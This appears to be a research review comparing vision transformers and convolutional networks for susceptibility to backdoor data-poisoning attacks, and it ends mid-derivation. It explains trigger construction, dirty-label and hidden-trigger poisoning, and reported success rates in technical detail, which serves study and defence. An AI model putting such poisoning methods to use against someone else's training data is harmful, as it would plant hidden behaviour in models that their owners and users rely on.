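# Are vision transformers or convolutional networks easier to backdoor? The measured evidence

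## Backdoor attacks, the two kinds of network, and what is measured

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training images so that the trained model gives a label the attacker chose whenever a certain trigger appears in an image, and behaves normally otherwise. Since 2022, several research groups have mounted the same attacks on the two main kinds of image classifier, vision transformers and convolutional networks, to see which is easier to backdoor, and their published answers conflict.

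In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic sign detector on data in which stop signs with a yellow square stuck on them were labelled as speed limits. The detector did about as well on ordinary signs as one trained on clean data (89.3% average accuracy against 90.0%), so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary signs would have had no reason to suspect a problem. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. They then put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

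### How the poison gets in

The simplest version is the dirty-label attack, which takes its name from the false labels on the poisoned images. It goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses some of the training images, usually at random.
2. The attacker puts the trigger on each of them.
3. The attacker changes their labels to the target class.
4. The victim trains a network on the mixture of poisoned and untouched images, in the ordinary way.
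5. At test time the attacker adds the same trigger to new images, and the network assigns them to the target class.

The attacker does not need to change the training procedure, because the trigger perfectly predicts the target label on the poisoned images, and networks learn to use whatever predicts the label. In a first experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, while their error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

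A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, so that someone who checks the data by eye finds pictures of iPods labelled "iPod" and throws nothing out. The example that matters most for comparing architectures is the hidden trigger backdoor attack (HTBA) of Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. Its poisons carry the right labels and also never show the trigger. The attacker takes an image from a source class, say a mountain bike, and pastes a patch on it to get $\tilde{s}$. The attacker also takes an image $t$ from the target class, say an iPod, and searches for a new image $z$ that solves

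$$\min_z \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty < \epsilon,$$

where $f$ gives the features that a network computes from an image. The constraint keeps every pixel of $z$ within $\epsilon$ of the iPod picture, so $z$ looks like an iPod and truthfully carries that label. In feature space, though, it lies close to the patched mountain bike. A classifier that learns to label $z$ "iPod" will tend to do the same with patched mountain bikes, which it meets for the first time when the attacker brings out the patch at test time.

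The price is that the attacker needs an $f$ to optimise against. Dirty-label patching needs no such knowledge.

### The triggers

The patch trigger and the blended trigger are two settings of one formula. If $x$ is the clean image, $k$ the trigger pattern, $m$ a mask that equals 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ the opacity, then the triggered image is

$$T(x) = (1 - \alpha m)\odot x + \alpha\, m \odot k,$$

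with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A patch trigger has $\alpha = 1$ and a small mask: the pattern simply replaces the pixels in one place, as in BadNets. A blended trigger has a mask that covers the whole picture and a small $\alpha$, which reduces the formula to $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha k$. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the blended version with a Hello Kitty cartoon as the pattern, and later studies have gone on using the cartoon.

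The value of $\alpha$ can differ between training and testing. Chen and colleagues found that a higher $\alpha$ makes the attack more likely to succeed but also more likely to be noticed, so an attacker would want a faint pattern in the training data, where people may look, and a stronger one later. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this in *You Are Catching My Attention*, which compared transformers with convolutional networks. They trained with $\alpha$ at 0.02 or 0.04 and tested with 0.2. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an $\alpha$ of 0.02 changes a pixel by at most 5 levels and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 by up to 51.

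Invisible triggers are meant to go unnoticed by people. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. The attacker draws random displacements on a coarse grid (4×4 in the main experiments), scales them down, and interpolates between the grid points to get a smooth warp for the whole image. Every poisoned image gets the same warp. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell altered images from genuine ones, people misjudged 28.0% of the images with WaNet, compared with 7.4% with a patch and 5.7% with a blended trigger.

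In developing WaNet, Nguyen and Tran noticed that networks trained only on clean and warped images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. They therefore added a "noise mode", in which other images get a randomly disturbed warp and keep their true labels. This assumes that the attacker runs the training, so *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, classes WaNet with the attacks that need control of training. An experimenter who only adds warped, relabelled images to a dataset is testing a simpler attack than the original, which affects later comparisons.

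*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents ISSBA, an attack that gives each image its own trigger. It uses a technique from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. One network, the encoder, learns to write a short string into an image while changing its appearance as little as possible, and a second network, the decoder, learns to read the string back. The attacker runs the chosen images through the encoder with, for instance, the name of the target class as the string. This adds faint noise over the whole picture that differs from image to image, so the victim's network has to learn what the noise patterns have in common instead of memorising one fixed pattern.

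Papers classify these triggers differently. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) classifies WaNet as a "blending-based" attack because it alters the whole picture, while Li and colleagues classify the blended trigger as invisible. Findings about "blending" in two papers may therefore concern different triggers.

### Filters and tokens

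A convolutional network (CNN) processes an image with small filters. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3×3, that slides across the image and responds wherever the pixels beneath it match its pattern. Each unit in the first layer therefore depends on a small window of the image, called its receptive field. Units in the second layer take input from a small window of first-layer units, so their receptive fields are larger. With plain 3×3 filters, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and $2n+1$ after $n$. Real networks also shrink the image between layers, which widens the receptive field much faster. VGG, ResNet, BiT (a scaled-up ResNet) and the more recent ConvNeXt all work this way.

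A CNN applies the same filter at every position, so one that has learned to detect a trigger in one corner can in principle detect it elsewhere. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit classifier had specialised in the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign detector, where the triggers were stickers that appeared at many sizes and angles, but they found groups of units in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the sticker was present.

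A vision transformer (ViT) begins by cutting the image into square tiles, usually called patches, which have nothing to do with the attacker's patch trigger. It turns each tile into a vector, the token, and adds information about where the tile came from. Then come layers of self-attention. If the rows of $X$ are the tokens, one attention operation computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q (XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W_V,$$

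where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the key vectors, the rows of $XW_K$. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one, and each token's new value is a mixture of all the tokens according to those weights. DeiT uses this design with a training recipe that gets by on about 1.2 million images instead of hundreds of millions. CaiT adds special attention layers at the end, and Swin restricts attention to local windows.

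In a standard ViT, a trigger in the top left corner of an image can influence the token for the bottom right corner in the first layer. A CNN combines information from the two corners only after many layers, when receptive fields are large enough to cover both.

The tiling also means that a trigger's position determines how it is divided among tokens. A 224×224 image cut into 16×16 tiles gives $14 \times 14 = 196$ tokens. If the trigger is a white square of 16×16 pixels, about half a per cent of the picture, and its top left corner is at (0,0), it covers the first tile exactly. One token is then all trigger, and the other 195 contain none of it. If the attacker moves the square to (8,8), the number of white pixels stays the same, but they now cover an 8×8 block in each of four adjacent tiles, so each of those four tokens is one-quarter trigger and three-quarters ordinary image.

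Yuan and colleagues tested these two positions, along with larger squares at (0,0). A 32×32 square there fills exactly four tokens, while a 24×24 square fills one token, half of two others and a quarter of a fourth. For HTBA, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) used a 30×30 patch, which cannot line up with a 16-pixel grid. Wherever it is placed, it touches between four and nine tokens and fills at most one. A CNN's overlapping filters have no comparable boundaries every 16 pixels, so an eight-pixel shift should affect it less.

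### The three rates

Write $f_\theta$ for the trained network, now taken to output a class label, $T(x)$ for an image with the trigger, and $y^*$ for the target class. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}} : y \neq y^*,\ f_\theta(T(x)) = y^*\}}{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}} : y \neq y^*\}}.$$

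Clean accuracy is ordinary accuracy on images without a trigger:

$$\mathrm{CA} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}} : f_\theta(x) = y\}}{\#D_{\text{test}}}.$$

The poison rate is the share of the training images that the attacker has altered:

$$\rho = \frac{\#D_{\text{poisoned}}}{\#D_{\text{train}}}.$$

Studies apply all three differently. The condition $y \neq y^*$ in the ASR excludes images that already belong to the target class, which would otherwise count as successes even when the trigger does nothing. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits this condition and defines ASR over all test images. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a network that classifies the target class correctly and ignores the trigger would then score about 10%, and a true ASR of 90% would come out as 91%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes,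 the difference is a tenth of a percentage point or less. Chen and colleagues, who worked on face recognition, accepted a prediction only when the network gave it a probability above 0.85, which makes success harder to achieve than in studies that take the top label whatever its probability.

An attacker wants the backdoored network to classify normal images as accurately as an unpoisoned one, so studies usually report clean accuracy for both and measure the drop. If the drop is large, a victim would probably catch the attack, even if its ASR is high.

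Nguyen and Tran replaced clean images with poisoned ones, whereas Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies and kept the originals. This barely changes the poison rate, since copies equal to 10% of the original set make up 9.1% of the enlarged one. It matters more that the rate doesn't show how the poison is spread across classes. Subramanya and colleagues made 600 poisons for each attack on ImageNet, which is only 0.05% of the training set. But ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, so 600 poisons equal half a class, and all of them were meant to make the network classify images of one particular class as one other. Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the same dataset, or roughly 120,000 images, and did not confine the poison to a single source class.

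### One source class or all of them

That contrast reflects two different attacks. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger should make the network classify an image of any class as the target class. In a single-source attack, the attacker only wants this to happen for images from one source class. For example, the network should classify patched mountain bikes as iPods, but the poisoned data doesn't train it to classify a patched dog in any particular way.

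The denominator of ASR therefore depends on the type of attack. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. For an all-to-one attack, the denominator is the 49,950 images outside the target class, and for a single-source attack, it is the 50 images of the source class. Subramanya and colleagues used the single-source design and averaged the results over ten randomly chosen pairs of classes so that no one pair would decide the outcome.

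The two attacks also require the network to learn different things. In an all-to-one attack, it can learn to let the trigger override everything else in the picture. In a single-source attack, the trigger appears in training, if at all, only in pictures of mountain bikes, so the network may learn to respond to the combination. An ASR of 60% therefore means that the trigger works on 60% of all images outside the target class in an all-to-one attack, but on 60% of mountain bike images in a single-source attack, where images of dogs are not counted. Nguyen and Tran also mention an all-to-all attack, which shifts each class to the next one, so there is no single target class to exclude from the denominator.

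### Three ways of training on the poison

The experimenter's last choice is how the poisoned data enter training. Comparisons between the two kinds of network use three regimes, which differ in how much of the network they let the poison change.

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so the poisoned images influence every feature the network forms. Chen and colleagues trained one of their two face-recognition networks this way. Large transformers are difficult to train from scratch because they overfit small datasets, which Doan and colleagues give as their reason for avoiding it.

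Full fine-tuning starts with a network that has already learned from a large clean dataset and adjusts all its weights on the poisoned one. Doan and colleagues fine-tuned transformers and CNNs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of the usual ImageNet, on three smaller poisoned datasets. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned much more lightly, giving networks already trained on ImageNet a single pass over a poisoned copy of it at a very low learning rate. The networks compared within a study are not always trained for equally long. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, compared Vim, which passes information along the sequence of tokens by a recurrent mechanism instead of attention, with the convolutional MambaOut. They fine-tuned Vim for three epochs (passes through the data) and MambaOut for ten.

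With a frozen backbone, the experimenter keeps all the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a new final layer on the backbone's features. Subramanya and colleagues did this for ten epochs in their main comparison, and Chen and colleagues had done it earlier with their second face-recognition network. Because the poisoned images don't change the backbone, the backdoor can work only if the features of triggered images already differ from those of clean images in a way that a single linear layer can use.

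Some triggers work in one training regime and fail in another. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl et al., 2021) reports that HTBA does not work on networks trained from scratch. The way its poisons are made may explain this. The attacker places each poison close to a patched source image in the feature space of a particular network, but a network trained from random weights will learn a different feature space, in which the two images may not be close. Freezing the backbone preserves the original feature space, so the images stay close.

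## The view that vision transformers are more susceptible

Subramanya and colleagues make the strongest case that transformers are easier to backdoor than CNNs. They ran the same attacks on seven networks, and ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, had a higher attack success rate than all three CNNs under every attack.

They assumed that the victim adapts a pretrained network using data that an attacker has tampered with. They used the single-source design described earlier, with 600 poisoned images in ImageNet (0.05%) and a frozen backbone. Their ten source-target pairs came from Saha and colleagues.

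The CNNs were VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50, and the transformers were ViT-Base and CaiT. The other two networks, PatchConv and ResMLP, fit neither group. PatchConv is a convolutional network that ends with an attention block instead of the usual average pooling. ResMLP cuts the image into tiles as a ViT does, but combines information across them with linear layers instead of attention.

The table gives ASR in per cent. The last column averages BadNets, HTBA and a WaNet attack.

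| Network | Type | BadNets | HTBA | Average of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CNN | 63.0 | 55.0 | 43.60 |
| ResNet18 | CNN | 56.2 | 41.8 | 41.33 |
| ResNet50 | CNN | 52.4 | 34.8 | 39.80 |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 69.6 | 61.4 | 57.60 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 68.67 | 81.6 | 59.85 |
| PatchConv | CNN with attention pooling | 46.2 | 38.4 | 40.00 |
| ResMLP | Tiles without attention | 27.0 | 23.2 | 26.00 |

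ViT-Base is 17.2 points above ResNet50 on BadNets and 26.6 points above it on HTBA. Both attacks paste a patch on the test image, and Yuan and colleagues also found that transformers are more sensitive to patch triggers than to blended ones.

The HTBA gap appears on almost every pair. In the supplement by Subramanya and colleagues, ViT-Base had a higher ASR than ResNet50 on nine of the ten pairs, and the two tied at 60% on the hot dog to toyshop pair. ViT-Base also had a higher ASR than ResNet18 on eight pairs. Its lead over ResNet50 varies a lot. ViT-Base classified 56% of patched slot machines as Australian terriers and ResNet50 only 6%, but for patched lighters classified as bees, the figures were 58% and 52%.

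### Why attention might favour the trigger

Subramanya and colleagues suggest two reasons why vision transformers may be more susceptible. One is that self-attention and the transformer blocks around it preserve low-level detail deep into the network, so a small patch still affects layers near the output. The other is that attention allows a few tokens to dominate the rest.

The arithmetic of attention shows how a few tokens could do this. The softmax gives token $j$ the weight

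$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

in the new value of token $i$, where $s_{ij}$ is a score that depends on what the two tokens contain. Suppose there are 196 tokens. If all the scores are equal, each token gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one token's score is 6 higher than all the others, its weight becomes $e^6/(e^6+195)$, or about 67%. A trigger that happens to produce high scores can therefore take over the mixture even though it covers very little of the picture.

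ResMLP computes the new value of token $i$ as $\sum_j M_{ij} x_j$, where $x_j$ is token $j$ and the matrix $M$ is the same for every image after training. A trigger in tile $j$ gets the weight $M_{ij}$, as would any other content in that tile. The trigger can still have an effect if its vector $x_j$ is large, but it cannot increase its weight. Subramanya and colleagues attribute this to the MLP parameters being frozen, which is a little loose, since the learned matrices of an attention layer are also fixed at test time. Attention differs because it recomputes the mixing weights for each image. In a partial test of the idea, they replaced the attention layers of a smaller ViT with MLP layers, and its ASR fell.

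Subramanya and colleagues also looked for signs that the trigger dominates. For the HTBA images, they computed heat maps of the regions that most influenced each prediction and measured how much the hottest region overlapped with the trigger. They used intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. CaiT scored 0.66, ViT-Base 0.47 and PatchConv 0.27, while VGG16 scored 0.19, ResNet18 0.07 and ResNet50 0.04.

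This fits the explanation, but the overlap scores could partly reflect ASR. Each map shows which parts of the image led to the class the network predicted, so when an attack fails and the network correctly predicts "mountain bike", the map should highlight the bike. Unless the average leaves out failed attacks, a network with a high ASR will therefore tend to score well on overlap whatever its architecture. Subramanya and colleagues mention no such exclusion. Within each group, the networks come in the same order on overlap as on ASR, both for CaiT, ViT-Base and PatchConv and for VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50.

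The choice of heat map could also explain the result, because the CNNs and the transformers needed different methods. Subramanya and colleagues checked this by trying three methods on ResNet18 and blacking out the region each highlighted. ASR stayed between 42% and 44%, close to its earlier level, so none of the three methods was finding the trigger. Their conclusion that CNNs cannot locate the trigger because of their architecture is still too strong, because they report that earlier work had used such maps successfully on CNNs with BadNets, where the trigger is visible in the training images.

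Subramanya and colleagues ran a simpler test that does not use heat maps. They pasted patches on a random half of ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on each network's features to tell patched images from unpatched ones. A backdoor on a frozen backbone relies on a similar distinction. ViT-Base had the highest detection accuracy and a high ASR, and ResMLP was low on both. VGG16 did not fit this pattern. According to the plot's caption, it had low detection accuracy and a high ASR. The paper's text describes the reverse, but only the caption agrees with the ASR table. Subramanya and colleagues do not consider the test conclusive.

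*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) uses the same feature of transformers to explain the opposite result in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. It attributes the less reliable backdoors in ViT-B and DeiT-S to global interactions between tokens, which can drown out a small local trigger. Swin, which uses local windows, and the convolutional ConvNeXt can pick up such a trigger in their early layers and pass it on.

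Both accounts are compatible with the formula above. A trigger token may get most of the attention weight or only about 1/196 of it, depending on the scores the network has learned to assign. Whether a given trigger dominates therefore has to be measured.

### Where the table departs from the claim

In their abstract, Subramanya and colleagues call ViT the least robust of the architectures they tested, but their table does not quite support this. CaiT has a higher average ASR than ViT-Base (59.85% against 57.60%) and is 20 points higher on HTBA. ViT-Base has the higher ASR on BadNets, but by less than a point. In the body of the paper, they describe CaiT as slightly less robust. CaiT is also a transformer, so this discrepancy does not weaken the case that transformers are more susceptible.

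CaiT's BadNets figure of 68.67% is also slightly odd. With 50 validation images per source class, an average over ten pairs should be a multiple of 0.2, as all the other patch-attack results are. CaiT's figure would instead fit an average over three, six or nine pairs, so CaiT may not have faced exactly the same set of attacks as the others.

VGG16 is a bigger problem for the claim. It is an old CNN, but its results on the two patch attacks are closer to ViT-Base's than to ResNet50's. It comes within 6.6 points of ViT-Base on BadNets and 6.4 on HTBA, and exceeds ResNet50 by 10.6 and 20.2 points. Whether the gap between ViT-Base and a CNN looks modest or large therefore depends on which of these two CNNs is used. The overall averages don't show this because VGG16 resisted WaNet unusually well. On the two patch attacks alone, VGG16 averages 59.0% and ViT-Base 65.5%.

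PatchConv helps separate the two parts of the explanation. It processes the image with convolutions and uses attention only to pool the result. Its ASR is lower than that of any CNN in the table on BadNets and falls between the two ResNets on HTBA. If attention made a network susceptible simply by letting a few positions dominate, the pooling block alone should have made PatchConv susceptible. The result fits better with the idea that attention makes a network susceptible by carrying detail through many layers, which PatchConv's convolutional trunk does not do. But this is weak evidence either way, because PatchConv differs from the ResNets in more than its pooling and its ASR on HTBA ranged from 6% on one pair to 80% on another.

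Subramanya and colleagues emphasize that ResMLP has the lowest ASR on both patch attacks, but this does not help to decide between transformers and CNNs, because ResMLP is neither. Several additional experiments in their supplement have the same limitation, because they compare transformers only with ResMLP. With a blended Hello Kitty trigger, ASR was 86.0% for ViT-Base and 62.0% for ResMLP. With a BadNets attack on five source classes instead of one, it was 59.0% and 21.4%.

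The table also includes only one size of the standard ViT, and size can matter a lot. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed Subramanya and colleagues' approach to attack three ViTs with BadNets on ImageNet. All three have 12 transformer blocks, but their token dimensions are 192, 384 and 768. With 1% of the data poisoned and no defence, ASR was 0.19% for the smallest network, 0.15% for the middle one and 97.02% for the largest, a ViT-Base. With 10% poisoned, it was above 97% for all three.

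So at one poison rate, the choice between a small and a large ViT affected ASR far more than the choice between a ViT and a CNN does anywhere in the table. Small ViTs are not always safe at low poison rates, since Subramanya and colleagues got an ASR of 69.0% with a ViT-Small and only 0.05% poison. The two experiments must differ in something besides the overall poison rate, possibly in how they distributed the poison, because Subramanya and colleagues concentrated all of theirs on a single source class. Larger networks don't always have a higher ASR either. ResNet50 is bigger than ResNet18 but has a lower ASR on both patch attacks.

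### Which network the hidden-trigger poisons were made for

A BadNets poison is the same picture whatever network the victim uses, but an HTBA poison is made for one network's feature space. Another network may represent it as an ordinary iPod with faint noise, in which case the final layer learns nothing about the trigger from it.

The benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) has separate tests for victims who use the feature extractor that the attacker optimised against and victims who use other networks. A comparison of architectures that mixed the two cases would make a network look more susceptible than it is if the poisons had been optimised against it.

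Subramanya and colleagues do not name the network they used to make their poisons. They adopted the settings of the original HTBA paper, in which Saha and colleagues had optimised against AlexNet, an early CNN. If they also used AlexNet, all seven networks were attacked with poisons made for a different network, and the transformers probably differed from it most. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, used a ResNet-18 to optimise faint triggers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The triggers worked well on other CNNs but only partly on a ViT. These triggers appear in the training data, unlike HTBA's, so the parallel is loose. Still, the result suggests that poisons made with a CNN would have understated the transformers' susceptibility.

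The opposite case would be more damaging. If the poisons had come from a transformer, the CNNs would have looked safer than they are.

The results make both cases unlikely. Most likely, each network faced poisons made for it, though this is an inference from the numbers. CaiT's ASR was higher with HTBA, where the trigger never appears in training, than with BadNets, where it appears openly, which would be hard to explain if the poisons had been made for another network. VGG16's ASR of 55.0% also suggests that its poisons were the right ones, since Saha and colleagues reached 49.2% when they attacked AlexNet with poisons made from its own features, using the same ten pairs and the same number of poisons on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

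Even so, HTBA would measure both how easily an attacker can move an image a long way in feature space, changing no pixel by more than 16 levels out of 255, and how well the final layer then learns from the result. The first step may be easier with some networks than with others. A network could have a high ASR because small pixel changes shift its features a great deal, which is closer to a weakness against adversarial examples (images altered at test time to fool an unpoisoned network) than to a tendency to learn triggers.

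BadNets involves only the learning, so it gives the cleaner comparison. The ViT's lead over the ResNets is smaller on BadNets than on HTBA (13.4 points rather than 19.6 over ResNet18, and 17.2 rather than 26.6 over ResNet50), while its lead over VGG16 is about the same on both. On BadNets, the two transformers are just under 70% and the three CNNs range from 52% to 63%.

### The 2022 version and the published one

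The paper's first version, *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), reports a BadNets result only for ViT-Base, so it lacks that comparison. It compares architectures only on HTBA, using six networks. It does not include WaNet or ResMLP, and it does not claim that ViT is the least robust architecture.

The stronger claim appears in the abstract of another version, *Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs for Backdoor attacks?*, which already ranks ViT as the least robust and ResMLP as the most robust. The paper published in 2024 keeps that ranking. However, Subramanya posted only the June 2022 text as a preprint, so readers who follow a citation to it will find the HTBA comparison but not the ranking or the BadNets results for CNNs.

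## The view that the ranking depends on the trigger

In Subramanya and colleagues' experiments, ViT-Base was easier to backdoor than the CNNs with every trigger. Yuan and colleagues found that the ranking depends on the trigger. Their transformers were slightly easier to backdoor than their CNNs when the trigger was a white square in the corner of the image, but far harder when it was a faint cartoon spread over the whole image.

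They started from the official ImageNet versions of DeiT-T and DeiT-S (the tiny and small DeiT models), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They put the trigger on 10% of the training images, relabelled these as the target class, and fine-tuned each network for one epoch at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The table gives the ASR in per cent. The coordinates mark the square's top left corner, and α is the blend ratio used in training. The blend ratio at test time was always 0.2.

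| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square at (0,0) | 91.53 | 94.08 | 96.29 | 96.30 |
| 24-pixel square at (0,0) | 92.74 | 95.53 | 97.10 | 96.64 |
| 32-pixel square at (0,0) | 93.53 | 95.70 | 97.52 | 98.75 |
| 16-pixel square at (8,8) | 92.43 | 94.58 | 91.07 | 94.04 |
| Hello Kitty blend, α = 0.02 | 94.83 | 94.73 | 21.21 | 21.64 |
| Hello Kitty blend, α = 0.04 | 99.22 | 99.89 | 91.48 | 94.81 |

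With all three squares at (0,0), both DeiTs have a higher attack success rate than both ResNets. But with the faintest blend, the DeiTs reach about 21% and the ResNets about 95%.

### How firm the reversal is

The DeiTs' lead on the squares is small, between 1.1 and 4.8 points when the two smaller networks are compared with each other and the two larger ones with each other. Every ASR for a square is above 91%, so there was little room for a wider gap. The difference looks bigger in the failure rates. The 16-pixel square at (0,0) failed on 8.5% of images with ResNet-18 and on 3.7% with DeiT-T.

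An attack that works about half the time would separate the networks better. Subramanya and colleagues' BadNets attack came closer to that rate, and its success rate on ViT-Base exceeded that on ResNet50 by a much wider margin. Doan and colleagues found patch attacks slightly more successful on ViTs than on CNNs. Other experiments therefore agree on the direction of the difference but not on its size.

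Moving the 16-pixel square by eight pixels removes the transformers' lead. DeiT-T lost 5.2 points and DeiT-S lost 2.3, while the two ResNets gained less than a point each. This put DeiT-T 1.4 points below ResNet-18 and DeiT-S 0.5 points below ResNet-50. Differences this small could come from chance in training, and Yuan and colleagues give only one figure for each setting. Even so, their evidence that transformers are more sensitive to patch triggers covers only squares that start at a tile boundary.

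The gap on the faintest blend is about 73 points, far too large to dismiss in this way, but it depends heavily on α. When Yuan and colleagues raised α from 0.02 to 0.04, the gap shrank to 7.7 points for the smaller pair and 5.1 for the larger. The ResNets stayed ahead, though at α = 0.02 they also lost 7 to 10 points of clean accuracy, while the DeiTs lost less than one.

A DeiT could end up at 21% because it barely learns the faint cartoon, or because it learns it but fails to recognise the version in the test images, which is ten times as strong (α = 0.2). Testing the same networks at α = 0.02 would distinguish these explanations, but the comparison includes only the stronger test.

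The light training makes it plausible that the 21% reflects how slowly transformers learn a faint trigger rather than any lasting resistance to it. In a separate experiment on DeiT-T with the aligned 16-pixel square, Yuan and colleagues got an ASR of 94.19% with 2% of the data poisoned but 0.02% with 1%. Halving α similarly cut the blend's ASR from 91% to 21%. Such sharp drops would be expected if a single epoch at a low learning rate is barely long enough for a DeiT to learn the trigger. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeiT-S and Swin-S for 5 epochs with BadNets but for 20 with WaNet, to get high ASRs with both.

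The same experiment raises a doubt about the patch result, because Yuan and colleagues did not train a ResNet with 1% poison. If a ResNet still learned the white square at that rate, the CNNs would be more susceptible to patch triggers too, at least under this training schedule. Zhu and colleagues' BadNets attack on two small ViTs also failed at 1%, but that experiment did not include a CNN either.

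Other results do not fit a simple division between patches and triggers that cover the whole image. If transformers resist spread-out triggers in general, they should resist WaNet, which warps the entire image. But the averages in Subramanya and colleagues' table imply a WaNet ASR of 41.8% for ViT-Base and 32.2% for ResNet50, the highest of their three CNNs. Subramanya and colleagues froze the backbones and Yuan and colleagues did not, so the training regime might explain the conflict just as well as the trigger.

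*BadRes* (2022) reports that blended triggers worked better than BadNets on a ViT and on BEiT, another vision transformer, where the blended attack success rate was 90.75%. It attributes this to a small pasted pattern affecting only some of the tokens, whereas a blended one reaches them all. Yuan and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a trigger concentrated in one token is the most effective. The two results can both be right, because whether a transformer is more sensitive to patches than to blends depends on the size of the patch and the strength of the blend. Ranking transformers against CNNs requires testing both on the same trigger, but *BadRes* makes its comparison among transformers.

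### Whether the trigger lines up with the tiles

Yuan and colleagues explain the patch results by the way a ViT cuts up the image. It turns tile $j$ into the token

$$e_j = E x_j + p_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the list of the tile's pixel values, $E$ is a learned matrix shared by all tiles, and $p_j$ encodes the tile's position. A white square that fills the tile makes $x_j$ entirely white, so this token starts out identical in every poisoned image. After the eight-pixel move, no token is all trigger, and the network has to pick the white out of a background that changes from image to image.

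They also averaged DeiT-T's attention maps over all its layers. Attention to the trigger's location rose markedly with the aligned square, but the shifted square and the blended cartoon changed the maps little. *DetectViT* (2026) reports that all the attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) converge on a trigger when it is prominent and confined to one place. The pattern differs for triggers that are less visible or more spread out.

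The shifted square drew little attention in these maps but still had an ASR of 91% to 94%, and the stronger blend did about as well. A backdoor in a DeiT can evidently work without drawing much attention on average. Attention could still account for the last few percentage points that the aligned square gains, or averaging over layers could hide a brief but important effect in one of them.

Sources also disagree about how much alignment matters. *TrojViT* (2022) describes a "huge" difference in ASR between two placements of the same trigger on a ViT, and predicts almost none on a CNN. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, ASR barely changed on ResNets, as *TrojViT* predicts, but it fell by only 2 to 5 points on DeiTs. *TrojViT*'s attack alters a network's stored weights instead of its training data, so the effect may be larger there.

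The trigger's position within a single tile also seems to matter. Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, trained ViTs on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images carrying a 4×4 white square. They moved the square along the tile's diagonal, from the top left corner (offset 0) to the bottom right (offset 12), and trained a new network for each position. The ASR was 93.51% at offset 0, peaked at 99.51% at offset 6, near the centre, and was 96.32% at offset 12. In ten repetitions on different tiles, the ASR was always higher at the centre than at the edge.

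The peak is doubtful because the offsets on either side of it gave 96.56% and 97.08%, hardly more than the far corner, and Deng and Zhou warn that their training results are unstable. The repetitions are better evidence than the single curve. If the centre of a tile is more sensitive, the shifted square in Yuan and colleagues' experiment had two disadvantages, because it was split among four tiles and each piece lay in a corner of its tile.

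### When the test trigger differs from the trained one

The experiments so far used the same square at test time as in training. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that backdoors in CNNs often fail if the attacker moves the trigger or changes its appearance after training. Deng and Zhou repeated this kind of experiment on both ViTs and CNNs. They call an altered trigger a quasi-trigger if it still works.

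Deng and Zhou trained the networks with a 4×4 white square in the bottom right corner of the image, then tested it at every other position. In the ViTs, the square still worked in other tiles if it was in the bottom right corner of the tile. It transferred less well in the CNNs. They then kept the square in its original position and varied its brightness from 0 to 255. The ViTs had a higher attack success rate than the CNNs throughout, and even a black square often activated a backdoor trained with a white one. Deng and Zhou present these results as heat maps and curves and do not state the size of the difference.

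The regular pattern in the ViTs follows from the formula for the token. Suppose the attacker adds a pattern $t$ to the pixels of tile $j$. The token becomes

$$E(x_j + t) + p_j = e_j + Et.$$

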